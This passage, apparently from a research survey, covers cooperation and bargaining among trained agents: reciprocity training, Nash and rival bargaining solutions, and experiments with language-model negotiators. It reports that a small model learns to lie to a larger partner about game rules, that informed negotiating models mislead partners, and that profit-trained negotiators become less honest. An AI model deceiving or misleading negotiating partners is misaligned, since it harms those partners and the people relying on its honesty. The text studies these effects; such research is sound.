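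An agent trained against a fixed partner can learn to deceive it. Piche and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that did not learn. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. Sometimes it falsely claimed that scissors beat rock, and therefore that it valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for fewer coins. In one such exchange, GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning was about arithmetic and did not mention that its partner might be lying.

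This result is an average over three training runs. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result after about 150 steps. Both fixed models ran at their low reasoning setting, so they might have detected the lie at a higher one. But the experiment shows that a model's knowledge of a simple fact isn't enough to protect it from a partner that has learned what the model will accept.

Further training can also make models more cooperative. In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) first trained two small models to imitate about 32,000 example games played by hand-written strategies such as tit-for-tat. This made both models too cooperative and easier to exploit. A second stage, which used GRPO with penalties for being exploited and for harming outsiders, is meant to correct this. In the prisoner's dilemma, hostile opponents'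 advantage over the agent fell only slightly, from about 0.33 to 0.312, and it's unclear what caused the drop. GRPO compares games within a batch, so a penalty that is the same for all of them has no effect. Arumugam and colleagues say they avoid this problem, but their published algorithm subtracts the same penalty from every game it compares.

### Cooperation that survives training

One obvious remedy for greed is to reward both agents with the sum of their payoffs. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained this way earned 49.9 each in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. Against greedy agents, they earned 17.5 while the greedy agents earned 50.6. An agent that always claimed the coins when it valued them more would have earned at least 25, so these agents must also have given away some coins that they valued more than their opponents did.

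Advantage Alignment, the method from the previous section that teaches agents to reciprocate, is meant to avoid both problems. The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split across eight training runs of the Qwen model.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
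| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

We can treat these averages as payoffs in a game between two owners, each choosing which kind of agent to use. Suppose first that the only choices are greedy agents and agents trained on summed rewards. A greedy agent is the better choice whichever kind the other owner picks, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. But switching to a greedy agent gains an owner only 0.7 against a cooperative agent, compared with 10 against a greedy one, so the reason to switch is almost entirely to avoid being exploited.

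Once owners can also choose Advantage Alignment, there are two equilibria, one in which both use greedy agents and one in which both use Advantage Alignment. Both owners get much more in the second. If the other owner uses Advantage Alignment, an owner gets 41.6 by using it too, 37.1 with summed rewards, and 30.0 with a greedy agent. If the other owner uses a greedy agent, an owner gets only 1.3 less with Advantage Alignment than with a greedy agent, and so loses little by trying for the better equilibrium. These figures are averages, and results varied a lot between runs.

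Results in Split No-Comm were similar. When paired with copies of themselves, Advantage Alignment agents earned 109.8 each, about 86% of the maximum, and greedy agents earned 82.5. Against greedy agents, Advantage Alignment agents earned 82.0 and a scripted cooperator earned 68.3. Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to maximize their own payoffs against fixed Advantage Alignment agents in Trust-and-Split. Unlike the agent that faced GPT-OSS-120B, the new agents learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned them the most.

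Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce reliable cooperation in the other two games. The prisoner's dilemma has only two actions, so copying a partner's action is easy. In the dividing games, a player has to work out whether its partner cooperated, using the values and, in Trust-and-Split, the messages as well.

Piche and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and ran each version three times. The numbers are average payoffs for agents playing copies of themselves.

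| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No practice against older versions of the agent | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison of games with the same starting conditions | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the Advantage Alignment term, agents became greedy in every game, so the other changes to training don't produce cooperation by themselves. But the term alone wasn't always enough. In Split No-Comm, agents also needed practice against older versions of themselves. In Trust-and-Split, where chance and private information make it harder to tell which choices helped, they also needed the comparison between similar games.

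Even the full method is unreliable. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, so the overall average of 41.6 describes neither group well. When Piche and colleagues tried the method on Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model's answers became malformed. They had kept the settings chosen for Qwen, so different settings might help. They also report that behaviour can depend on the format in which the prompt asks for an action, and they used a single format that worked well enough.

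## The Nash bargaining solution and its rivals

Agents that learn to cooperate must still settle how much each gets, and in games such as chicken the definition of equilibrium does not determine this. Some bargaining theories try to predict the division that self-interested players will reach, while others recommend a division that an impartial arbitrator could defend. A rule can be good for one of these purposes and bad for the other.

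### The bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, reduced a negotiation to a feasible set $F$, the payoff pairs the players can reach by agreement, and a disagreement point $d = (d_1, d_2)$, the payoffs they get if they fail to agree. The players can agree to choose between two agreements by lottery, so $F$ is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one payoff pair for every such problem. Nash assumed that both players are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences.

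Suppose two players divide a pie, and both get 0 if they don't agree. Player 1 gets a share $x$ and values it at $x$. Player 2 gets the rest and values it at $\sqrt{1-x}$. Player 2 is risk-averse, because it is indifferent between a certain quarter of the pie, which it values at 0.5, and an even chance of the whole pie. Player 1 is risk-neutral and would want a certain half in exchange for the same gamble.

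### Nash's solution

Nash's theory places four requirements, or axioms, on a solution:

- **Efficiency.** No other feasible payoff tuple is better for both players.
- **Symmetry.** If the problem looks the same with the players swapped, both get the same payoff.
- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which agreement the rule selects.
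- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some agreements become unavailable, but the selected one is still available and the disagreement point is the same, the rule still selects it.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It selects the feasible payoffs that maximise the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point:

$$\max_{u \in F,\; u \ge d} (u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

For the pie, the product is $x\sqrt{1-x}$, which is largest at $x = 2/3$, where player 1's payoff is 0.667 and player 2's is 0.577. An equal split doesn't maximise the product because moving one hundredth of the pie from player 2 to player 1 would raise player 1's payoff by 2% and lower player 2's by only 1%. Further transfers keep raising the product until the two percentages are equal, so the risk-averse player gets the smaller share.

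The proof that no other rule works is short:

1. Rescale both players' payoffs so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). For the pie, this means multiplying player 1's payoffs by 1.5 and player 2's by about 1.73.
2. No feasible payoffs now add up to more than 2. If some did, the players could move slightly from (1, 1) towards them, and the product would rise above 1.
3. Draw a square that contains the whole feasible set, treats the players symmetrically and has one side on the line where payoffs add up to 2. If the square were the feasible set, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1).
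4. The actual feasible set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so independence selects the same point. Scale invariance lets us undo the rescaling.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter possessions. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If Bill kept the ball, which he values at 2 and Jack values at 1, Bill would gain 14 and Jack 4. The total gain would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall from 60 to 56. Nash calls the units of these payoffs arbitrary, so the larger total is no reason to prefer that exchange.

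### Three other rules

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could gain without leaving the other worse off than under disagreement. For the pie, both maximums are 1, so the rule sets $x = \sqrt{1-x}$, which gives $x \approx 0.618$. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* that a different set of four axioms leads to a unique solution.

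The egalitarian rule maximises the smaller of the two gains, which usually means making them equal. Here it also gives $x \approx 0.618$, but only because both players value the whole pie at 1. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the gains, $x + \sqrt{1-x}$, and gives $x = 3/4$.

Two changes to the problem separate the rules. The table shows player 1's share of the pie.

| Rule | Original problem | Player 1 gets 0.2 if they disagree | Player 2's payoffs doubled |
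|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.733 | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.694 | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.725 | 0.828 |
| Utilitarian | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 |

When player 1 can count on 0.2 without an agreement, Nash's rule maximises $(x - 0.2)\sqrt{1-x}$, and player 1's share rises to 0.733. The utilitarian division stays the same because that rule ignores the disagreement point. Doubling player 2's payoffs doesn't change the division under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, but it does under the other two. The egalitarian rule gives player 2 less, because player 2 now needs less pie to match player 1's gain. The utilitarian rule gives player 2 the whole pie, because each slice now adds more to total welfare if player 2 gets it.

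If both changes happened together, the utilitarian rule would give player 1 a payoff of 0, when it could have had 0.2 by refusing to agree. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, raises this problem for agents that compromise but cannot communicate. He argues against choosing a compromise by rescaling everyone's payoffs and adding them up, because some agents may end up worse off than with no compromise.

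He also shows that agents can reach an efficient outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their payoffs. Each rule therefore implies a set of weights. If player 1's payoff in the original problem has a weight of 1, player 2's has a weight of 1 under the utilitarian rule, 1.15 under Nash's rule and 1.24 under the other two.

All four rules are efficient and symmetric in problems like this one. They differ in the other properties that people have asked for:

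| Rule | Ignores the scale of payoffs | Ignores the removal of rejected agreements | Never penalises a player for better options | Never leaves a player worse off than disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Egalitarian | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Utilitarian | no | yes | no | no |

### Should rejected agreements matter?

Critics of Nash's rule have mostly attacked the independence axiom. If a new law stops player 1 from getting more than two thirds of the pie, Nash's rule still selects $x = 2/3$, even though player 1 then gets the most it can and player 2 makes all the concessions. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule accounts for player 1's lower maximum and reduces its share to about 0.48.

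Nash defended the independence of irrelevant alternatives by arguing that if both players would settle on a certain agreement when every option is available, they should be willing to rule out some of the other options in advance. A defender of the axiom can add that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on agreements nobody expects to reach, such as one that gives a single player everything. This gives each player a reason to come up with extreme proposals in its own favour, since they improve its position even if the other player would never accept them.

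A related complaint is that Nash's rule lacks monotonicity. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) traces this complaint to Kalai and Smorodinsky. Suppose that two players can agree on payoffs of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.75, 0.75), or randomise among these, and get 0 each if they disagree. Nash's rule selects (0.75, 0.75). If the option (1, 0.7) is added, player 2 can get at least as much as before, and usually more, for any given payoff to player 1. But Nash's rule now selects (1, 0.7), so player 2's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules would raise both payoffs to 0.77.

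Nash's answer is defensible as a prediction, because the new option raises player 1's payoff by a third and lowers player 2's by only 7%, so player 1 has more reason to hold out for it. It is harder to defend as advice to an arbitrator, because if player 2 discovers the new option and expects the arbitrator to use Nash's rule, player 2 has a reason to hide it.

### Comparing payoffs between players

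The usual objection to the egalitarian and utilitarian rules is that they depend on comparisons between players, which are hard to justify unless the payoffs share a unit. Nash's rule avoids these comparisons by ignoring the scale of each player's payoffs. But if player 2's payoffs doubled because it really became twice as hungry, we might want the division to change, and Nash's rule would keep it the same.

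Nash's rule also gives a player less if they are risk-averse. Poor people may avoid risk because they can't afford to lose, so the rule could give them less because they are poor. That may be a realistic prediction of how people bargain, but few people would call it fair.

Under Nash's rule, an owner can improve its agent's position by misreporting the agent's attitude to risk, but not by multiplying all the agent's reported payoffs by ten. If player 2 reports a payoff of $1-x$ instead of $\sqrt{1-x}$, the rule gives it half the pie instead of a third, and its true payoff rises from 0.577 to 0.707.

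Even a small disagreement about which rule to use can leave both players with nothing. Suppose both players state their demands at the same time and get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole pie. Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly the whole pie is a Nash equilibrium. If player 1 follows Nash's rule and demands 0.667, while player 2 follows the egalitarian rule and demands 0.382, the demands exceed the pie by about 5% and both players get nothing.

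### Where the disagreement point comes from

So far we have taken the disagreement point as given. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1972 distinction between fixed and variable threats. Threats are fixed if the situation determines what happens without an agreement, as when an unsold object stays with its owner, and variable if each player can choose how to retaliate and commit to doing so.

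In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to variable threats. The players first choose threats, which together determine the disagreement point, and then the product rule selects an agreement. Each player picks the threat that leads to the best agreement for itself, so it cares about hurting the other player as well as protecting itself. In the pie example, raising player 1's disagreement payoff by 0.2 increases its share from 0.667 to 0.733. Lowering player 2's disagreement payoff by the same amount increases player 1's share to 0.735, so the ability to cause harm is worth about as much to player 1 here as a fallback of its own.

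Threats can even leave a player worse off than if nobody had negotiated. Suppose Row can either leave Column alone, which gives each player 5, or attack, which gives Row 4 and Column 0. Column has no actions, but the players can pay each other. Without bargaining, Row prefers not to attack, so each gets 5, which is already the highest possible total. If Row first commits to attacking unless they reach an agreement, the disagreement point becomes (4, 0). An agreement not to attack then raises the total from 4 to 10, and Nash's rule splits the gain of 6 equally, so Column pays Row 2 and they end up with 3 and 7 respectively. Treutlein shows that Nash's rule with disagreement points of this kind can give outcomes worse than a Nash equilibrium.

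Column should ignore the threat if Row could still change its mind, because attacking would lower Row's own payoff by 1. If Row can commit, a defender of the theory can say that the threat exists whether or not a bargaining rule includes it, and that players who reason correctly never carry it out. But a rule that rewards threats also gives agents a reason to acquire the means to harm each other, and if two agents misjudge each other's commitments, they may have to carry out their threats.

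### Alternating offers

Axioms describe an agreement without explaining how players would reach it. In an earlier version of the paper on threats, Nash (1950) derived his solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the best-known model of negotiation in 1982. Player 1 proposes a division, and player 2 either accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round. They take turns until one of them accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds, and each round of delay multiplies both payoffs by a discount factor $\delta$.

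Many divisions are possible in a Nash equilibrium, because players can threaten to reject anything less. But a player won't really reject an offer that is better than waiting, and only one outcome survives in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Each player offers just enough to make the other indifferent between accepting and waiting a round to make its own offer. Let $x$ be player 1's share when it makes the offer and $y$ its share when player 2 does. Then

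$$\sqrt{1-x} = \delta\sqrt{1-y}, \qquad y = \delta x$$

and solving these equations gives $x = (1+\delta)/(1+\delta+\delta^2)$.

| Discount factor | Player 1's share if it makes the first offer | Player 1's share if player 2 does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.429 |
| 0.9 | 0.701 | 0.631 |
| 0.99 | 0.670 | 0.663 |

Both shares approach Nash's 2/3 as the players become more patient. Multiplying the first equation by $x$ gives $x\sqrt{1-x} = \delta x\sqrt{1-y} = y\sqrt{1-y}$, since $\delta x = y$, so the two offers have the same Nash product. They lie on opposite sides of 2/3, where that product is largest, and the gap between them shrinks to zero as $\delta$ approaches 1.

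The result depends on equal patience. If both players value the pie linearly but have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the more patient player gets 71% when it makes the first offer and 64% when it doesn't. Nash's symmetry axiom rules out this kind of advantage.

The model also helps identify the right disagreement point. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, study two reasons to settle, impatience and the risk that talks will break down. In both cases, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, provided the payoffs and the disagreement point match the reason for settling.

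Suppose that each rejection carries a small risk of ending the talks, and that player 1 would then get 0.2 and player 2 nothing. Player 1's share approaches 0.733. Now suppose that the players settle only because they are impatient, and that player 1 has a standing offer elsewhere worth 0.2. Its share stays near 2/3, because a threat to leave for 0.2 isn't credible when staying is worth more than three times as much.

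In a simpler model by Rasmusen, players choose how tough to be, and toughness can make the talks break down. The player with the larger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough, which leads to an even split in equilibrium.

### Side payments and the coco value

Bargaining is simpler when players can pay each other and value money equally. They can then choose the outcome with the most total money and divide it as they like. For a given disagreement point, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all give each player half of the surplus over that point. The utilitarian rule no longer selects a division, because every way of sharing the maximum has the same total.

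Kalai and Kalai use this to define the cooperative–competitive value, or coco value, for any two-player game with side payments. They split every cell of the payoff table into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players get the average of their payoffs. In the competitive part, each gets half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so what one gains the other loses. The coco value adds the highest payoff in the cooperative part to each player's minmax value in the competitive part:

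$$\text{coco}_1 = \max_a \frac{u_1(a) + u_2(a)}{2} + v, \qquad \text{coco}_2 = \max_a \frac{u_1(a) + u_2(a)}{2} - v$$

Here $v$ is Row's minmax value in the zero-sum game where Row's payoff is $(u_1 - u_2)/2$.

Consider a game in which Column can earn a lot, but only if Row gives up a little:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays bottom | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

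The highest average payoff is 5, when Row plays top and Column plays left. In the competitive part, Row gets −5 or 0 from top but 0.5 from bottom whatever Column does, so Row plays bottom and $v = 0.5$. The coco value is (5.5, 4.5). To achieve it, the players play top and left, which earns Column 10, and Column then pays Row 5.5.

We get the same answer by treating bottom as Row's threat. Disagreement then gives (1, 0), agreement adds 9 to the total, and the players split those 9 equally. Row would play bottom anyway in this game. But the coco value treats purely destructive threats the same way, and it is (7, 3) in the game where Row can attack Column.

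Side payments can help both players. In an example by Kalai and Kalai, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Player 1 earns \$3 per customer and player 2 earns \$1. Each earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn \$300 and \$100. Without side payments, Nash's solution is to toss a coin for the beach and send the loser to the airport, which gives them \$420 and \$140 on average. With side payments, player 1 takes the beach and pays player 2 \$160, leaving them with \$440 and \$240.

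Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only one that satisfies five axioms in games without private information:

- The payoffs add up to the largest possible total.
- A player who gets more than the other in every cell doesn't end up with less.
- Adding a constant to one player's payoffs in every cell adds the same constant to its value.
- An action that only duplicates a mixture of existing actions changes nothing.
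- A player never loses by having an additional action.

They defend the last axiom by arguing that an arbitrator should not punish players for revealing more options. The attack example weakens that defence, because the extra option there only causes harm.

The coco value requires enforceable agreements and players who care only about expected money. It is also limited to two players, because it uses the minmax value of a zero-sum game, which is defined only for two. Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative strategic games* defines a value for any number of players that equals the coco value when there are two.

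In larger groups, there is also a risk that some members will leave and make their own deal. Suppose that three agents can earn 12 together, any two can earn 10, and one alone earns nothing. Nash's solution gives each agent 4, but any two could leave and get 5 each. No division of the 12 prevents this, since every pair would need at least 10, which would take a total of 15. Treutlein shows that Nash's solution is sometimes unstable in this way.

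### When the players don't know each other's values

The bargaining rules above use both players' payoffs as inputs, but in many negotiations each player knows only its own. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied the simplest case, in which a seller owns an object that a buyer might want. The seller values it at $v_s$ and the buyer at $v_b$, and each knows only its own value. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in some interval, and the intervals overlap. No trading procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

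- Honesty is each trader's best policy if the other is honest.
- Each trader, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well as without trading.
- No outsider pays a subsidy.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and never when the seller does.

The first condition is less restrictive than it looks. If traders bluff in an equilibrium of a bargaining procedure, an intermediary can ask for their true values and bluff for them in the same way. This creates a procedure in which traders report honestly and the results are the same, so the theorem applies to every equilibrium of every bargaining procedure.

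According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, the theorem holds because both traders need a reward for revealing their values, and the gains from trade are too small to cover both rewards. One way to make the buyer honest is to charge it the seller's value, so that its own report affects only whether it gets the object. The buyer then keeps the entire gain, $v_b - v_s$. Making the seller honest in the same way would require paying it the buyer's value, so it would also receive the entire gain, and a third party would have to cover the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives.

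If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average gain from efficient trade is 1/6. By Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula, the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible is also 1/6.

They also work out the best procedure without a subsidy for these values. The traders exchange the object only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves this, in which both traders name a price and trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In equilibrium the seller asks for $\frac{2}{3}v_s + \frac{1}{4}$ and the buyer offers $\frac{2}{3}v_b + \frac{1}{12}$. If the seller's value is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.6, the seller asks for 0.52 and the buyer offers 0.48, so they don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have helped both.

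About 44% of beneficial trades fail this way. But these are the trades with the smallest gains, so the traders lose only about 16% of the total possible gains.

The theorem has exceptions. If the buyer always values the object more than the seller does, a fixed price between the two ranges works. Efficient trade may also be possible when the values are discrete. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, with equal probabilities. If the price is 2 and either can refuse it, they trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. If every value in between has even a small chance of occurring, this no longer works.

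A weaker goal is to fix a price from outside and require only the trades that both sides would accept at that price. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) shows that this goal can be met for a single object, but not when there are several units or several types of goods.

Private information can also change how players divide the gains when they do trade. *Alternating-offer bargaining with the global games information structure* (Tsoy, 2018) studies alternating offers between players whose private values are correlated. As offers become more frequent and the correlation approaches perfect, the best outcomes become efficient, but the division of gains generally differs from the Nash solution's.

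## Trained agents that bargain

Experiments on bargaining agents measure whether the agents reach a deal, how large their total gain is, and how they divide it. If a seller would accept \$1 or more and a buyer would pay up to \$2, a sale at any price in between creates a total gain, or surplus, of \$1, and the price only determines how they split it. If the agents divide several items or choose a quantity, they can also agree on a deal that is worse for both than some other deal.

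### Agents with the Nash product built in

Kramár and colleagues (2022) built Nash's bargaining solution into agents that play the board game Diplomacy, in which players make agreements that nobody enforces. The agents estimated how well both sides would do under various joint plans, then looked for a plan where the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal was high. Agents that could negotiate this way did better than agents that couldn't, but they were vulnerable to agents that made deals and then broke them. Agents that broke deals gained much less from it once the others retaliated.

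Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, used the Nash product in two different places. One was the training procedure, which builds up a collection of policies:

1. Start with one policy for each player, such as random play.
2. Play the policies against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
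3. Use the table to choose a mix of policies.
4. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from that mix, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

The rule used in step 3 decides which opponents the agents prepare for. Li and colleagues tried choosing the mix with the highest Nash product. In practice they maximised its logarithm,

$$\sum_i \log(u_i(x) - d_i)$$

where $x$ is a probability distribution over joint choices of policies. This function is concave, so small uphill steps can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the best one.

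Li and colleagues tested the rules on a game called Colored Trails, where two players each offer a trade of coloured chips to a third, who accepts one offer or neither. All three then spend chips to move towards a flag. They ranked the rules by how close the agents came to Pareto-optimal outcomes. Rules based on the Nash bargaining solution took five of the top six places.

Li and colleagues studied the search that agents use to choose their moves in Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which always add up to 10, and both get 0 if they haven't agreed after ten turns. Before each move, the agent guesses the other player's values, tries out possible continuations and scores the results. Most of the agents scored a result by their own payoff or some other measure, but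 two that played against people, the "cooperative" and the "fair" agent, used the product of both players' payoffs.

In this study, 129 people played 547 games against five agents for real money. Other pairs of people played 483 games with each other and averaged 6.93 points each.

| Agent | Person's average payoff | Agent's average payoff | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
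| First competitive agent | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Second competitive agent | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative agent | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Fair agent | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |

People reached a deal with each other in 99.8% of games and with the agents in 96.2%. Only the fair agent's games with people had a combined payoff about as high as games between people, but most of the benefit went to the person. An owner who cared only about the agent's payoff might prefer the independent learner, which earned 6.50 compared with the fair agent's 5.98, although the margins of error overlap.

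Accommodating partners probably account for some of the independent learner's result. Its games with people had a Nash product of 38.1, compared with 23.5 in games between agents. The fair agent's Nash product was similar in both settings, at 44.2 with people and 42.6 between agents.

We can't tell from these results how much the Nash product itself helped. Li and colleagues picked the five agents from more than a hundred, including the cooperative and fair ones because they had already produced the highest welfare and the least inequality in games against other agents. The agents also differed in how they were trained.

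### Haggling over a price

Language models usually negotiate without any such rule, but their deals can still be compared with Nash's solution. The comparison is easiest when they bargain only over a price. If both sides value money linearly and get nothing without a deal, the Nash price is midway between the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models negotiate with copies of themselves over ten cheap goods such as rice and soap. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. In each of up to six rounds, both agents named a price and sent a message. As soon as the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the average of the two. Each model played 80 games under each of four conditions, which differed in what the agents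 knew about each other's limits. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Who knows what | Deals reached | Average price, relative to the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Both know both limits | 99–100% | 0–7% of the surplus below |
| Only the seller knows both | 98–100% | 8–21% below |
| Only the buyer knows both | 99–100% | 13–18% above |
| Each knows only its own | 98–100% | from 3% below to 10% above |

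When both agents had complete information, the average price was close to the midpoint price predicted by the Nash bargaining solution. Individual deals may have been further from the midpoint, since prices above and below it cancel out in an average.

The high deal rates are less impressive than they look, because the buyer's limit was never below the seller's. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was between \$1.20 and \$2.10 and the buyer's between \$2.10 and \$3.00. A price of \$2.10 would always have suited both, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem that private information must prevent some beneficial trades doesn't apply.

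When only one agent knew both limits, the uninformed agent got more of the surplus in both conditions and with all five models. In theory, the informed agent should be able to take most of it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agent opened with an ambitious price and the informed agent conceded towards it.

The informed agents got the smaller share even though they tried to use what they knew by misleading their partners. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rated their honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true and 2 means withholding information without lying.

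In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in which the agents didn't know whether any price would suit both of them. For a third of the 600 items, no price did. Five somewhat older models (o3, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) played as both buyer and seller against every model, including themselves, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The seller posted a price, and then the agents took turns for up to ten rounds.

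When a beneficial trade existed, the models completed it 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and its role. They often split the surplus very unevenly. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 77% of the surplus as a seller and 47% as a buyer. It opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up about half of its remaining margin in each round, which was fast enough that its high opening price didn't lose it deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, and had both the smallest share of the surplus (24%) and the lowest completion rate (86%).

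Better bargainers did not come closer to an even split. When o3 played itself, the seller got 68% of the surplus, while two copies of DeepSeek-V3 split it almost equally. Posting the first price gives the seller an advantage, which o3 seems to have used more fully than DeepSeek-V3. All the models had instructions to open ambitiously and concede gradually, so these figures reflect how well they carried out that style as much as any style of their own.

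o3 got good prices by pressing sellers, but this pressure also led some of them into bad deals. When no price suited both sides and o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum price in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. A high deal rate is therefore a good result only if the deals benefit both parties.

### Training negotiators for profit

Both studies also trained small models to earn more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with two reinforcement-learning methods, rewarding it with its share of the surplus. When they trained only the buyer, the average price fell by about 45% of the surplus. When they trained only the seller, it rose by 35% with one method and 47% with the other. The 47% rise put the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. The trained agent also became less honest in both roles, although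 nothing in the reward encouraged lying.

They then trained one model to play both roles against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour, though we might hope that two equally skilled agents would settle at the midpoint. The agents also closed fewer deals, and total gains fell by up to 14% of the available surplus compared with the untrained model. The agents' messages remained polite and bland while their offers went past what the other side could accept.

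The scoring used in training may have contributed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran every scenario 16 times and replaced the agent's profit in each run with its rank among the 16. Suppose a tough offer earns 55% of the surplus three times out of four and loses the deal otherwise, while a moderate offer always earns 50%. The moderate offer earns more on average (50% against 41%), but the tough offer outranks it three times out of four. Training on ranks can therefore reinforce behaviour that loses too many deals.

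Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models first to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1 and then, with reinforcement learning, to negotiate against GPT-4.1. The table follows the smaller model as a buyer facing GPT-4.1. The last column, the product of the other two, is the share the model could expect from each possible trade.

| Stage | Deals reached | Share of surplus in a deal | Expected share |
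|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5% | 22.4% | 12% |
| After imitation | 69.8% | 40.8% | 28% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.8% | 20.4% | 14% |

Imitation helped this buyer in every respect. For most other combinations of model, role and opponent, it raised the agent's share of the surplus in closed deals but lowered the deal rate, so counting only closed deals can easily make an agent look like a better negotiator. The worst case was the larger model as a seller against the other test opponent, o3-mini, where the deal rate fell from 94.5% to 41.0%. Even if this seller had received 68% of the surplus in each closed deal, the highest share Bergemann and colleagues report for any group of sellers at this stage, it would have averaged about 28% across all negotiations, less than the 31% it got before training.

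Reinforcement learning then reversed most of these changes. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which gives an agent the same score for walking away from a bad trade as for accepting it, and a positive score only for profitable deals. This may explain why the smaller model, as a seller, began accepting more losing deals. It doesn't explain the results for the buyer in the table, whose share of the surplus halved while its deal rate stayed the same. That share was part of the agent's reward, so training reduced something it was supposed to increase, possibly because the share made up at most 1 of the 2.5 points available. The rest rewarded correctly formatted actions and consistent offers.

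### Deals that waste part of the surplus

When two sides bargain only over price, any deal that benefits both captures the whole surplus, but business contracts usually involve more than a price. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied contracts that set both a quantity and a payment. They mention that Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

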